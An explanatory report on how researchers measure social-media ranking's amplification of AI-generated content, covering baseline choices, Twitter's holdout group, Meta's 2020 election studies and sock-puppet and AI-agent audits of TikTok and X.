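# Auditing how platforms amplify AI-generated content, and who has access to audit them

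## What amplification means and how it can be audited

Algorithmic amplification is the extra exposure that a platform's ranking software gives a kind of content, beyond what that content would have had if the platform had arranged its feeds differently. Researchers have studied it mostly for politics, for instance whether ranking shows one party's posts to more people than another's. The same question applies to AI-generated content, meaning text, images, audio or video that a generative model has made wholly or mostly. Some of this is AI slop, low-effort material that accounts post in volume to attract views.

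Platforms such as TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and X no longer just list the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. Each runs a recommender system, software that chooses and orders what each user sees. The company keeps the record of what it showed to whom, while outsiders see only their own feeds, public pages and whatever the company chooses or is legally required to share. Amplification is hard to measure partly because it must first be defined and partly because outsiders have limited access to the data.

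### One post's path through a feed

Suppose somebody posts a short AI-generated video from an account with 300 followers. Sources divide the recommendation process that follows into different stages. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) treats moderation as a separate stage, and TikTok lists five steps for its For You feed. Most of what they have in common fits into four stages: gathering candidates, ranking, filtering and mixing.

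When a user opens the app, the system picks a shortlist from everything the platform hosts, sometimes billions of items. It has to do this with little computation, without analyzing any one post closely. The video gets onto a follower's shortlist because that person follows the account. It can get onto a stranger's shortlist because the stranger's friends liked it, or because people with similar viewing habits watched it. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, found that all five platforms they compared also include some content unconnected to the user's network or history. An account with 300 followers depends almost entirely on these ways of reaching strangers.

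Ranking then gives each candidate a score. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) describes engagement prediction as the core of nearly every such system. A model estimates how likely this user is to like, share, comment on or finish the post, and a formula adds up the weighted estimates. Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1 and a share a weight of 10. If the model expects a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a share for the AI video, its score is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. A friend's holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a share scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 and ranks below it. The formula has no term for AI, but it will still rank AI videos higher if people finish and share them more than other videos.

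Filters work before and after scoring. They drop posts that break the platform's rules, posts the user has already seen, and often spam. In the mixing stage, the system assembles the feed from the remaining posts, breaks up runs of posts by one creator or with one soundtrack, and inserts advertisements. Staff can also intervene at this stage. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy cite leaked TikTok documents on "heating", the manual boosting of chosen videos until they reach a set number of views.

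Whatever the user does next affects later recommendations. Finishing the video changes the next round of predictions, and following the account puts its later posts on the shortlist.

### Prevalence, reach and amplification

If users upload a million posts to a platform in a day and 200,000 are AI-generated, the prevalence of AI-generated content among uploads is 20%. If the platform's ranked feeds deliver 100 million views that day and 12 million go to AI-generated posts, those posts have a reach of 12 million views and a 12% share of exposures. None of these figures measures amplification. Prevalence can double because generators got cheaper, and reach can double because the platform doubled its users, without any change in the ranking.

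Amplification needs a second feed to compare with. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, use this formula for a given kind of content:

$$A = \left(\frac{\text{share of exposures in the ranked feed}}{\text{share of exposures in the baseline feed}} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

The baseline is the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. If 12% of posts in the ranked feed and 8% of those in the chronological feed are AI-generated, amplification is 12/8 − 1, or +50%. Zero means the two feeds contain equal shares, and a negative figure means the ranked feed contains a smaller share.

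*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) measures amplification by counting people instead of posts. It takes the proportion of users with ranked feeds who encountered at least one tweet from a given set, and divides it by the same proportion among users with chronological feeds. An encounter meant that at least half the tweet stayed on screen for half a second. Counting people can miss the amplification of slop. If ranking shows the same people ten AI videos a day where they would otherwise have seen one, the count of people doesn't change, but the AI videos' share of exposures rises tenfold.

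Counting the people reached also makes it risky to audit one account at a time. Suppose two slop accounts each reach 100 people through chronological feeds and 150 through ranked feeds, in equally large groups of users. Each account has an amplification of +50%. But if the chronological feeds reach the same 100 people for both accounts, while the ranked feeds reach two separate sets of 150, the pair reaches 100 people through chronological feeds and 300 through ranked feeds, an amplification of +200%. Huszár and colleagues therefore report group and individual figures separately.

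A ratio can also make a small change look large. A rise from 0.2% to 0.3% of the feed is +50% too, but it adds only one post in a thousand. Partly for this reason, and partly because the ratio is undefined on days when the chronological feed contained none of the content being measured, Morosini and colleagues subtract one share from the other in day-by-day comparisons. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), a study of X, instead adds 1 to the numerator and denominator so that the ratio is always defined.

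### The baseline problem

Amplification on the imaginary platform changes sign when its 12% is compared with uploads instead of the chronological feed. AI-generated posts are 20% of uploads, so amplification is 12/20 − 1, or −40%, even though the feeds are the same. The platform could truthfully say that it suppresses AI-generated content, and a critic could truthfully say that its ranking boosts it. The platform's claim would be about whether the whole system holds back uploads of this material, while the critic's would be about whether ranking shows people more of it than the accounts they follow would.

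A feed of posts picked at random would, on average, match the mix of uploads, so the −40% is in effect a comparison with a random feed. In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) list random feeds, chronological feeds and earlier versions of the recommender as possible baselines. They argue that none is neutral, and that comparing several algorithms is probably more useful than choosing one.

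Chronological order has become the usual baseline for measuring amplification, but it works poorly for slop because it favors accounts that post most often. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) notes this weakness in its comparison of Twitter feeds. If a user follows ten accounts, nine of which post once a day while the tenth posts eleven AI images, the chronological feed is 55% AI-generated. A ranked feed that was still 20% AI-generated would have an amplification score of −64%.

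The two feeds also draw on different pools of posts. As Morosini and colleagues note, X's For You feed includes accounts the user doesn't follow, so their ratio captures the whole effect of switching feeds and can't isolate the effect of ordering. Social Media Today reports that X now uses Grok, its own AI model, to rank the Following feed by default, with chronological order as an option. An auditor who doesn't change the setting will compare one ranked feed with another.

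The most serious problem with using a chronological feed as the baseline is that past ranking has already influenced which accounts people follow. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich showed this in *The Myth of the Algorithm* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) by simulating 100 accounts with interests drawn from the same distribution. The ranking artificially boosted a few of them, and in each round every account had a 5% chance of following each account in its feed. After 50 rounds, they compared the ranked feed with a chronological one and measured no amplification, because the boosted accounts had gained so many followers that they filled the chronological feed too. When the ranking was fair for those 50 rounds and strongly boosted the accounts only afterwards, the ranked feed gave them about four times as many impressions as the chronological one.

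The simulation is very simple (real people don't follow accounts at random), but the mechanism should carry over to any AI-content account that gained its followers through recommendations. For overtly harmful material, Lum and Lazovich suggest dropping the baseline and counting impressions. That works well for an AI-made fraud video but less well for slop, since much slop is merely unwanted and the dispute is about how much is too much.

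A new TikTok account has no chronological baseline because it follows nobody and its Following feed is empty. TikTok (2023) explains that a new user either picks categories of interest or starts with a general feed of popular videos. Users in Europe can switch personalisation off, an option that the EU's Digital Services Act requires. The For You feed then shows popular videos, according to the company statement *Our compliance with the Digital Services Act* (Moncrieff, 2023). That feed provides a rough baseline, but popularity is partly a product of earlier recommendations.

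Researchers have had to build their own baselines. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) ran automated accounts with set interests. One of its baselines was the average rate of videos matching those interests in the early phase, before any marked rise. If the same method were applied to AI-generated content, an account shown 8 AI videos among its first 200 and 60 among the next 200 would go from 4% to 30%, an increase of 650%. This measures what personalisation added, so it would miss a starting feed that was already heavy with AI videos.

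Whichever baseline an audit uses, errors in identifying AI-generated posts and the length of the test can both distort the result. If a detector catches every AI post but also flags 5% of the others, the 12% and 8% in the first example become 16.4% and 12.6%, and the measured amplification falls from +50% to +30%. Stray and colleagues note that users took three to six months to adapt in some experiments, and that creators change what they make to suit a new algorithm. Slop producers can probably adapt faster than most, so a short test may understate the long-run effect of a ranking change.

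### Methods of audit and who can use them

Reading the source code shows which signals enter the ranking and which filters exist. It usually doesn't show how much each one counts, because the weights and trained models are separate from the code. Company engineers can read the code at any time, but others can read it only if the company publishes it, as X has done with part of its system. Even then, outsiders can't confirm that the published code is the code in use. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one, an audit of news apps, had inspected source code.

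Scraping means collecting public pages automatically. It can measure prevalence and, where pages display view counts, reach. If the sample of uploads is representative, dividing the AI-generated share of views by the AI-generated share of uploads gives amplification against the uploads baseline. Scraping can't show what a particular person's feed contained, so it can't be used to compare that feed with a chronological one. It doesn't require the platform's cooperation, but it can lead to legal trouble.

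In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run their own accounts and record what the platform shows them. Because they control what each account does, they can change one thing at a time and attribute the difference to the platform's response. They can also open the ranked and chronological feeds of a single account on the same day, which is how Morosini and colleagues obtained their ratios. The findings hold for accounts that behave like the puppets, but scripted accounts behave more predictably than people do, and platforms may suspend the ones they detect. Any research team with enough money and technical skill can attempt such an audit.

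Recruiting users solves the realism problem because their behaviour is real. Volunteers let researchers record their feeds, for example through a browser extension, and some studies also alter the feed or assign people to different settings. But volunteers bring years of history that researchers neither control nor fully see, they may not resemble other users, and recruiting them is expensive. A browser extension also misses whatever people watch in a phone app.

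A holdout experiment keeps randomly chosen users off the ranking algorithm and compares them with everyone else. Twitter did this with 1% of its users when it introduced its personalised timeline in 2016. Random assignment at that scale gives stronger causal evidence than the other methods, but only the platform can arrange it. Holdout users still see posts that other people found through ranking and shared, so Huszár and colleagues expect their figures to understate the true effect.

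All these methods except code audits observe only outputs. Bekavac and Mayer point out that such tests can show how a system behaves but not why. A researcher who found that AI videos were amplified by 50% would still not know whether the cause was the weight given to shares, a recommended-accounts panel or staff manually boosting ("heating") videos.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law, gives some outsiders access to more than the public can see. Its heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. There have been 28 of these since 31 August 2026, when the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026). The Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual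 turnover, while national authorities supervise smaller services (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Under Article 34, each of these very large services must assess at least once a year the systemic risks it creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and minors, and must consider its recommender system as a factor. Auditing firms, which the platform itself pays, check its compliance every year. Regulators can demand an explanation of how the recommender works. Researchers can ask for data that is already visible on the platform, and those vetted by a national regulator (the Digital Services Coordinator) can also ask for non-public data. Bekavac and Mayer note that the provision neither mentions source code nor excludes it, so it is unclear whether researchers can ask for that too.

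## Experiments run by the platforms: Twitter's holdout group and Meta's 2020 election studies

The best-known platform experiments, one by Twitter and a set by Meta, use data from 2020, when generative models produced very little of what people saw in their feeds. Both companies' systems have changed since, so the results describe only the earlier systems. The designs are still the closest published research has come to measuring amplification directly, but the dispute over Meta's studies shows how hard it is to rely on a test that the company under study controls.

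### Twitter's holdout group

In 2016, Twitter, now X, randomly chose 1% of accounts to keep off its ranked timeline as the experiment's control group. Users in this group saw tweets and retweets from the accounts they followed, newest first. Another 4% of accounts formed a comparison group with the same ranked timeline as everyone else. Twitter randomly added new accounts to the experiment as people created them, and each account stayed in its group permanently. By mid-2020 the two groups together had about 9.3 million daily users, nearly 2 million of them in the control group.

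Huszár and colleagues, most of them Twitter employees, used the two groups to study tweets by legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. They tracked 3,634 accounts from 1 April to 15 August 2020. For each party and each day they calculated

$$a = \left(\frac{T + 1}{4C + 4} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

where T is the number of people in the ranked group who encountered at least one of the party's tweets that day, and C is the same count for the control group. The 4 is there because the ranked group had four times as many accounts. The added constants again keep the ratio defined when C is zero. If 7,999 people in the ranked group and 999 in the control group saw a party's tweets, its amplification was 8,000/4,000 − 1, or +100%.

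Ranked timelines increased every party's reach, tripling it for some. In six of the seven countries, the main right-wing party gained significantly more than the main left-wing party. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Germany was the exception, with no significant difference. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

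When the researchers looked at politicians one by one, they found no significant link between party and amplification, which ranged from below zero to 400%. Group figures can still differ because they also depend on how much the members' audiences overlap. The group-level finding is therefore about the combined reach of parties, and it doesn't mean that ranking favored a tweet because its author was conservative. The researchers left the cause open.

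The team then applied the method to about 6 million news articles linked in roughly 100 million tweets. When it used political ratings from the company AllSides, partisan outlets gained more than centrist ones, and the partisan right gained slightly more than the partisan left. When it used ratings from another company, Ad Fontes Media, the partisan left had unusually low amplification (10.5%), and most other groups differed little. The result therefore depended on the labels, which had also influenced what the team studied. It had planned to test abusive tweets and misinformation as well, but put politics first in June 2020 because better outside data existed for it. An audit of AI-generated content would face the same problem, since someone has to decide which posts count as AI-generated.

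The design is strong because accounts were assigned to the two groups at random. The groups therefore had, on average, the same tastes and political leanings, so those can't explain a difference in what they saw. Twitter's apps also logged what appeared on each screen. Because the control accounts had never had a ranked timeline, ranking had less influence on whom they followed than it would in a test that moves people to an unranked feed after years of ranked ones. It still had some influence, because Twitter gave the control group personalized search results and follow suggestions.

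A holdout can't measure how ranking changes what people post. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* raises this point about Meta's experiment, since ranking may lead people to post different content, which users in both groups then see. AI slop posted to suit ranked feeds would reach the holdout group too, so comparing the groups would miss part of ranking's effect.

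The ranked timeline also kept changing during the experiment, partly because Twitter used the results to improve it. It has changed much more since then. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) notes that X published a new version of its recommender in January 2026, with an updated prediction model, and that the weights it published in August cut the value of a predicted reply from 13.5 to 5. The 2020 figures therefore can't show what X amplifies now. It is unclear whether X still maintains the holdout.

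### Meta's 2020 election studies

In 2020 researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, approached Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University about studying the platforms' role in that year's US election. Stroud and Tucker brought in 15 more academics. The project ran several experiments, and its test of chronological feeds is the most similar to Twitter's holdout. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported it in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*.

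Meta's test of a chronological feed covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Participants had accepted a survey invitation at the top of their feeds and agreed to share their activity. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Meta showed a randomly chosen group of them the newest posts first and left the others on the ranked feed.

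Switching people to the chronological feed cut their daily use by about a fifth. Those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average US user, and those who were switched spent 37% more. These figures come from *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), a statement by the Center for Social Media and Politics, Tucker's center at New York University. The statement also gives the changes in what Facebook users saw. The last column below reverses those changes to show how much ranking raised or lowered each kind of content compared with the chronological feed.

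| Content on Facebook | Average share of feed | Change after switch to chronological | Implied amplification by ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | −13% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | −41% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | +75% |

Facebook's ranking held back sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught posting falsehoods, but it boosted uncivil posts. A platform's effect on one kind of unwanted content is therefore weak evidence of its effect on another, and these figures don't show whether the ranking would have boosted or reduced AI slop.

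The surveys found no significant effect on polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Stroud and Tucker suggested that three months may have been too short, or that people also get political information elsewhere. The large changes in exposure matter more for an audit of amplification.

The companion experiments also changed what people saw without measurably reducing polarization. Removing reshared posts cut political news in the feed by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, and people who saw no reshares knew less about the news. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third in a study of 23,377 users. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes a test that removed political ads for six weeks.

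*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the project, reports that exposure to such sources was low for the average user and highly concentrated. The median Facebook user got 1.1% of what they saw from these sources, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of all such content, according to Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney (*Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare*, UTS, 2026). If exposure to slop is as uneven, an audit that reports only an average will not show that a minority of users see most of it.

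Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also removed these sources' posts for half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Exposure to the sources fell by about 70%, but none of the ten outcomes tracked on each platform changed. Rizoiu points out that this removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, so the test was weak.

### The dispute over the emergency measures

Meta changed the feed it used as the control while the experiments were running. In a letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the company had introduced 63 "break-glass" changes around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues hadn't reported them. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by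 about 24% from 3 November. They argued that these temporary measures, rather than Facebook's normal ranking, might account for a considerable part of the gap between the two feeds.

The measures could have affected 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If they cut untrustworthy content by 24% on those days, the ranked feed would have contained about 3.0% of it without them, instead of 2.6%. That would be 32% less than in the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. If the cut applied throughout the experiment, the difference would be 22%. These estimates are rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and a surge of election falsehoods may have hidden part of the drop. They suggest that the measures inflated the effect but don't account for all of it.

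The control feed probably changed more than once. Dean Jackson, who worked on the congressional investigation of the January 6th attack on the US Capitol, describes 12 of the 63 measures in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (2024). One demoted posts in proportion to how likely Facebook's software rated them to be hate speech or incitement, and Meta withdrew it in early December. Meta withdrew another, which targeted keywords about voter fraud, on 30 November. It restored both after 6 January, by which time the experiment had ended.

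Jackson reports that the feed study's researchers stood by their process and results, and said they had cautioned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caveat is fair, but readers could not tell from it that the ranking had changed during the test. Bagchi and colleagues also warn, more broadly, that a company that knows it is being studied could adjust its algorithm to look better. They don't show that Meta did this, and the election gave Meta an obvious other reason to change its ranking.

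The project had already faced a dispute over a different baseline. One of its papers compared the audience that could have seen each political news link with the audience that saw it, and concluded that Facebook's curation increased the separation of liberals and conservatives. Solomon Messing, then at New York University, objected in a 2023 letter that the data on individual links didn't support this. The authors replied that Messing accepted the differences between the two audiences as statistically significant.

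### What the company's permission costs

Twitter's researchers gave an unusually full account of the company's part in their work. They chose their own hypotheses, but Twitter decided whether to give them staff time. The public policy, investor relations, legal and communications teams all had to approve the paper before it was submitted. None of them asked for changes, and the researchers knew of no paper that Twitter had ever blocked, though it could have done so. The company's lawyers and privacy staff, rather than a university ethics board, reviewed the project.

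Meta gave up more control. It could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, it couldn't censor findings, and the lead academics had the final say over the text. It also paid for the research, and Courthouse News counts 12 Meta co-authors on the feed study. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor whom the project appointed to evaluate it, called the studies rigorous and "path-breaking" but described the arrangement as "independence by permission". *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that he also found that "Meta set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers."

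Meta had some control over the measurements in its 2020 election studies. The academics saw platform-wide data only in aggregate, and Meta's software predicted users' political leanings. In *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, critics argue that relying on a company's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) reject the charge that the project gave Meta control over how variables were coded, but they agree that companies have too much power over access to data. Both positions are partly right, because the academics decided how to analyze the data and what to write, but outsiders still can't rerun Meta's classifiers on Meta's logs.

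The company can also publicize its interpretation of the results more widely than the researchers can. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the 2023 papers as evidence that the platforms do little to polarize people. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* quotes Stroud as saying that Clegg's comment was "not the statement we would make."

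Meta's role in these studies was public, but Joe Bak-Coleman and co-authors found that nearly a third of social media research had undisclosed ties to industry, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). Industry-linked studies were also more likely to focus on particular topics, a bias that would be expected if companies influence which questions researchers ask.

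A company can also decline to take part. Jackson notes that Meta had no such partnership for the 2024 election. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), Tucker and Jenny Allen wrote that year that platforms rarely agree to collaborate on such experiments. Part of the 2020 work can't be repeated in the United States even with Meta's consent, because the researchers identified untrustworthy sources using verdicts from Meta's fact-checking program, which the company ended there in April 2025.

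### Platform experiments published since 2025

The closest recent equivalent to Twitter's holdout is an experiment in India. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a TikTok-like platform of about 200 million users. The platform replaced the ranked feeds of 2 million randomly chosen users with random posts and kept 6 million others as controls. The users with random feeds spent 35% less time on the platform and viewed 27% fewer toxic posts, meaning abusive political posts about India's Muslim minority.

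Part of that second drop came from people viewing fewer posts overall. Control users saw about 19 toxic posts among 247 in a month, or 7.7%, while the other group's averages work out to about 14 in 212, or 6.5%. Ranking therefore amplified toxic posts by roughly 18% against a random baseline, less than the headline figure suggests.

Kalra's agreement with the platform put no restrictions on publishing the results, because the paper doesn't name the company. But without the name, readers can't check the findings against the actual service. Users consented only through the platform's terms of service, which avoids the bias of studying volunteers but means they never chose to take part in the study.

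*Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) describes an experiment with 2.1 million users of the Chinese app WeChat that compared articles chosen by an algorithm with articles shared by users' contacts. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that temporarily boosted videos of celebrities telling people to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% instead of falling, and some of the increase in engagement lasted for weeks after the boost ended. The researchers attribute this to the recommender learning from people's responses that they liked celebrity videos. A brief promotion of AI-generated videos, for instance to launch a new tool, could have a similarly lasting effect, and an auditor who arrived later would find no boost in the ranking rules to explain it.

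These experiments sorted content by party, source, toxicity or topic, and none separated AI-generated posts from human-made ones. No published test appears to have done so, though companies may have run one privately. Twitter set up its holdout group to improve its product, and the public learned what it showed about politics only because employees proposed a paper and the company let them publish it.

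## Experiments run without permission: sock puppets, AI agents and altered feeds

Researchers can experiment on a platform's feed without its consent by using sock-puppet accounts or recruited users. The main studies of this kind measured politics, hostility or interests such as gaming and cooking. None measured AI-generated content, but their methods could be applied to it.

### Training accounts on TikTok

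TikTok suits sock puppets because its For You feed depends little on whom a user follows. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that feed treated Democrats and Republicans alike. Each week from 30 April 2024 until the election, the researchers set up 21 new accounts, each on its own Android phone with a faked location in New York, Texas or Georgia. Software trained the accounts by playing up to 400 recent videos on each, for a minute apiece, from channels that supported one party. A few accounts in Georgia received no training and served as a neutral comparison. After a day's pause, each account spent six days on the For You feed, watching ten videos an hour for up to ten seconds each. The team then wiped the phones and started again.

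The team collected 284,093 recommended videos from 323 usable runs. Three large language models classified the videos from their transcripts, voting on whether each was political and which party it supported or attacked. Only about a quarter of the recommendations had a transcript, but a check of videos without one suggested that the sample was representative.

The Republican accounts received about 11.5% more material that agreed with their side than the Democratic accounts did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side, mostly attacks on Democrats. Attacks on an account's own party made up 14.2% of recommendations for Democratic accounts and 5.8% for Republican ones, while praise for the other party made up 2.9% and 2.3%. Together these total 17.1% and 8.1%, so the Democratic accounts saw about twice as much opposing material, and the 7.5% appears to be a gap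 in percentage points.

These figures compare two groups of accounts, so they don't measure amplification against a chronological feed, which a new TikTok account doesn't have. For a baseline, the team built 48 models of what the accounts would have seen if recommendations had followed only public metrics such as likes, comments and follower counts. The real Republican skew was much larger than the models predicted. Republican videos had a small advantage on some of these metrics, but it would have had to be 9.4 times as large to explain the skew. TikTok also uses signals that outsiders can't see, such as how long people watch, so a hidden difference in watch time remains possible.

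Another possible cause is the training material. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican channels were more often run by independent creators. If TikTok groups users by the type of creator they watch, this difference could have affected what it recommended to the accounts. An audit of AI slop could have the same problem. If one group of accounts trained on AI-made animal videos and another on human-made news, their feeds could differ because of the subject matter rather than the use of AI.

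In *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment around the same election. They used about 200 accounts, which viewed 217,064 different videos, to study how the feed responds to an interest in news and politics.

### How quickly a feed responds

*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* measured how quickly TikTok responds to a user's interest. Between June and August 2024, researchers ran 42 bots that simulated an interest in gaming, food or both, each for about a week and 3,000 videos. They used the AI model GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge from a video's description and hashtags whether it matched the bot's interest. If it did, the bot liked the video, rewatched it up to three times and followed its creator. If not, the bot moved on after playing 5–10% of it.

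The researchers found that the share of matching videos jumped after an average of 66 videos for gaming, 140 for food and 93 for both. Over the whole run, 67% of the gaming bots' videos and 52% of the food bots' videos matched their interests.

The food and gaming bots also serve as baselines for each other. In several of the gaming runs, food videos made up only 2–4% of the feed, so the food bots saw roughly 15 to 20 times as much food content. This probably overstates the effect, because the gaming bots kept skipping food videos, which gave TikTok a reason to show fewer of them. TikTok removed the bots without any interests, so they couldn't be used as a neutral baseline.

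Matching videos had fewer likes on average than the others. A feed can therefore fill with videos that aren't especially popular if the user keeps responding to them. That could happen to someone who watches AI slop, though the researchers tested only two topics and chose both because they are plentiful on TikTok.

A later audit found that the feed's response depends heavily on the topic. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 64 accounts in September 2025, with two groups of eight for each of four topics. Half of the accounts first watched 25 videos that took one side on the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics. They then spent about an hour a day on the For You feed for 15 days. Whenever GPT-4.1 classified a video as matching an account's topic and opinion, the account watched it to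 the end, liked it and bookmarked it. The accounts did the same with cooking videos, which served as a neutral topic.

Over the 15 days, the eight accounts trained only on US politics received 5,117 videos on that topic. The flat-earth accounts received 735 on theirs, the vaccination accounts 126 and the climate accounts 6. Cooking videos took over the feeds of the last three groups but leveled off at about a quarter of the politics accounts' feeds. The other 32 accounts trained on both cooking and one of the four topics, and cooking dominated all their feeds, even after a second round of training on the controversial topic.

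Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity alone explains this, because hashtags about vaccination and US politics have similar total use. But those totals are a poor measure of how many new videos TikTok can recommend. An auditor who doesn't know the supply can't tell whether a feed has few videos on a subject because TikTok is holding them back or because few exist.

In January 2026 the team ran four more accounts, which trained equally on left-leaning and right-leaning videos about US politics and responded to both. About 85% of their political recommendations were left-leaning at the start and about 90% at the end (roughly −0.7 and −0.8 on a scale from −1, all left-leaning, to +1, all right-leaning). Ibrahim and colleagues had found a Republican skew 14 months earlier, but in accounts that each trained on one side. Four accounts over ten days provide too little evidence to show that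 TikTok's ranking had changed direction, and Pecher and colleagues note that events in the United States at the time may have influenced the result.

### AI agents on X

Scripted bots are predictable, so Morosini and colleagues had GPT-4o act as 14 personas. Each persona combined an age, gender, race, education and home city with one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center. For every post on the screen, GPT-4o chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The team instructed it to choose one of the first three at least once every five posts. They ran 1,120 such accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024. Each account had eight ten-minute sessions a day, half on the For You feed and half on the Following feed, and together the accounts recorded more than 200,000 exposures to posts.

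Each persona had 80 accounts with identical instructions. The researchers left 20 of them unchanged as a baseline and gave three other groups of 20 a different age, gender or location. X can see the birth date on an account, and it can guess gender from the display name and location from the internet address. The aim was to measure

$$\Delta_\pi(s_1, s_0) = E[Y \mid S = s_1, \pi] - E[Y \mid S = s_0, \pi]$$

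where Y is something measured in the feed, such as the share of toxic posts, S is what the platform can see about the account, and π is the way the account behaves. E stands for the average. Suppose that one group of accounts claims to be 25 and another claims to be 55, while both follow the same instructions. If toxic posts make up 5% of the younger group's feeds and 6% of the older group's, Δ is 1 percentage point, and it must come from X's response to the stated age. Among real people this comparison would be ambiguous, because 55-year-olds and 25-year-olds also click on different things.

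On average, changing the profile made little difference. Of 18 average effects, two were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and neither remained so after correcting for the number of tests. Among effects for individual personas, 26 of 252 were significant, when about 13 would be expected by chance. The effects for individual personas often pointed in opposite directions, which would explain why the averages were close to zero. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts.

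Comparing the two feeds gave clearer results. The team first averaged each account's daily shares, so every account counted equally, however much it saw. The table shows the results and the For You shares they imply.

| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Implied share of For You feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
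| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

The figure for left-leaning posts isn't statistically significant (95% confidence interval −14.6% to +2.1%). Right-leaning posts gained about equally among left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, which is hard to explain as X showing people what they already agree with. The overall averages also combine very different results, such as an 80% gain for toxic posts among left-leaning accounts and no significant gain among right-leaning ones.

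Toxic posts were rare, and the confidence interval for their overall amplification is wide (+14.4% to +69.7%) despite more than 200,000 exposures. If AI-generated posts are about as rare on X, an audit of this size would estimate their amplification about as imprecisely.

The Following feed was also an imperfect baseline because, before the experiment, each agent chose whom to follow from X's own page of suggested accounts. Anything X promoted through that page reached both feeds, so the ratio doesn't measure that promotion.

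### Changing what real users see

Experiments with real people can show how a feed affects its users as well as what it contains. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues rearranged the X feeds of 1,256 American volunteers during the 2024 presidential campaign without the company's help. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method.

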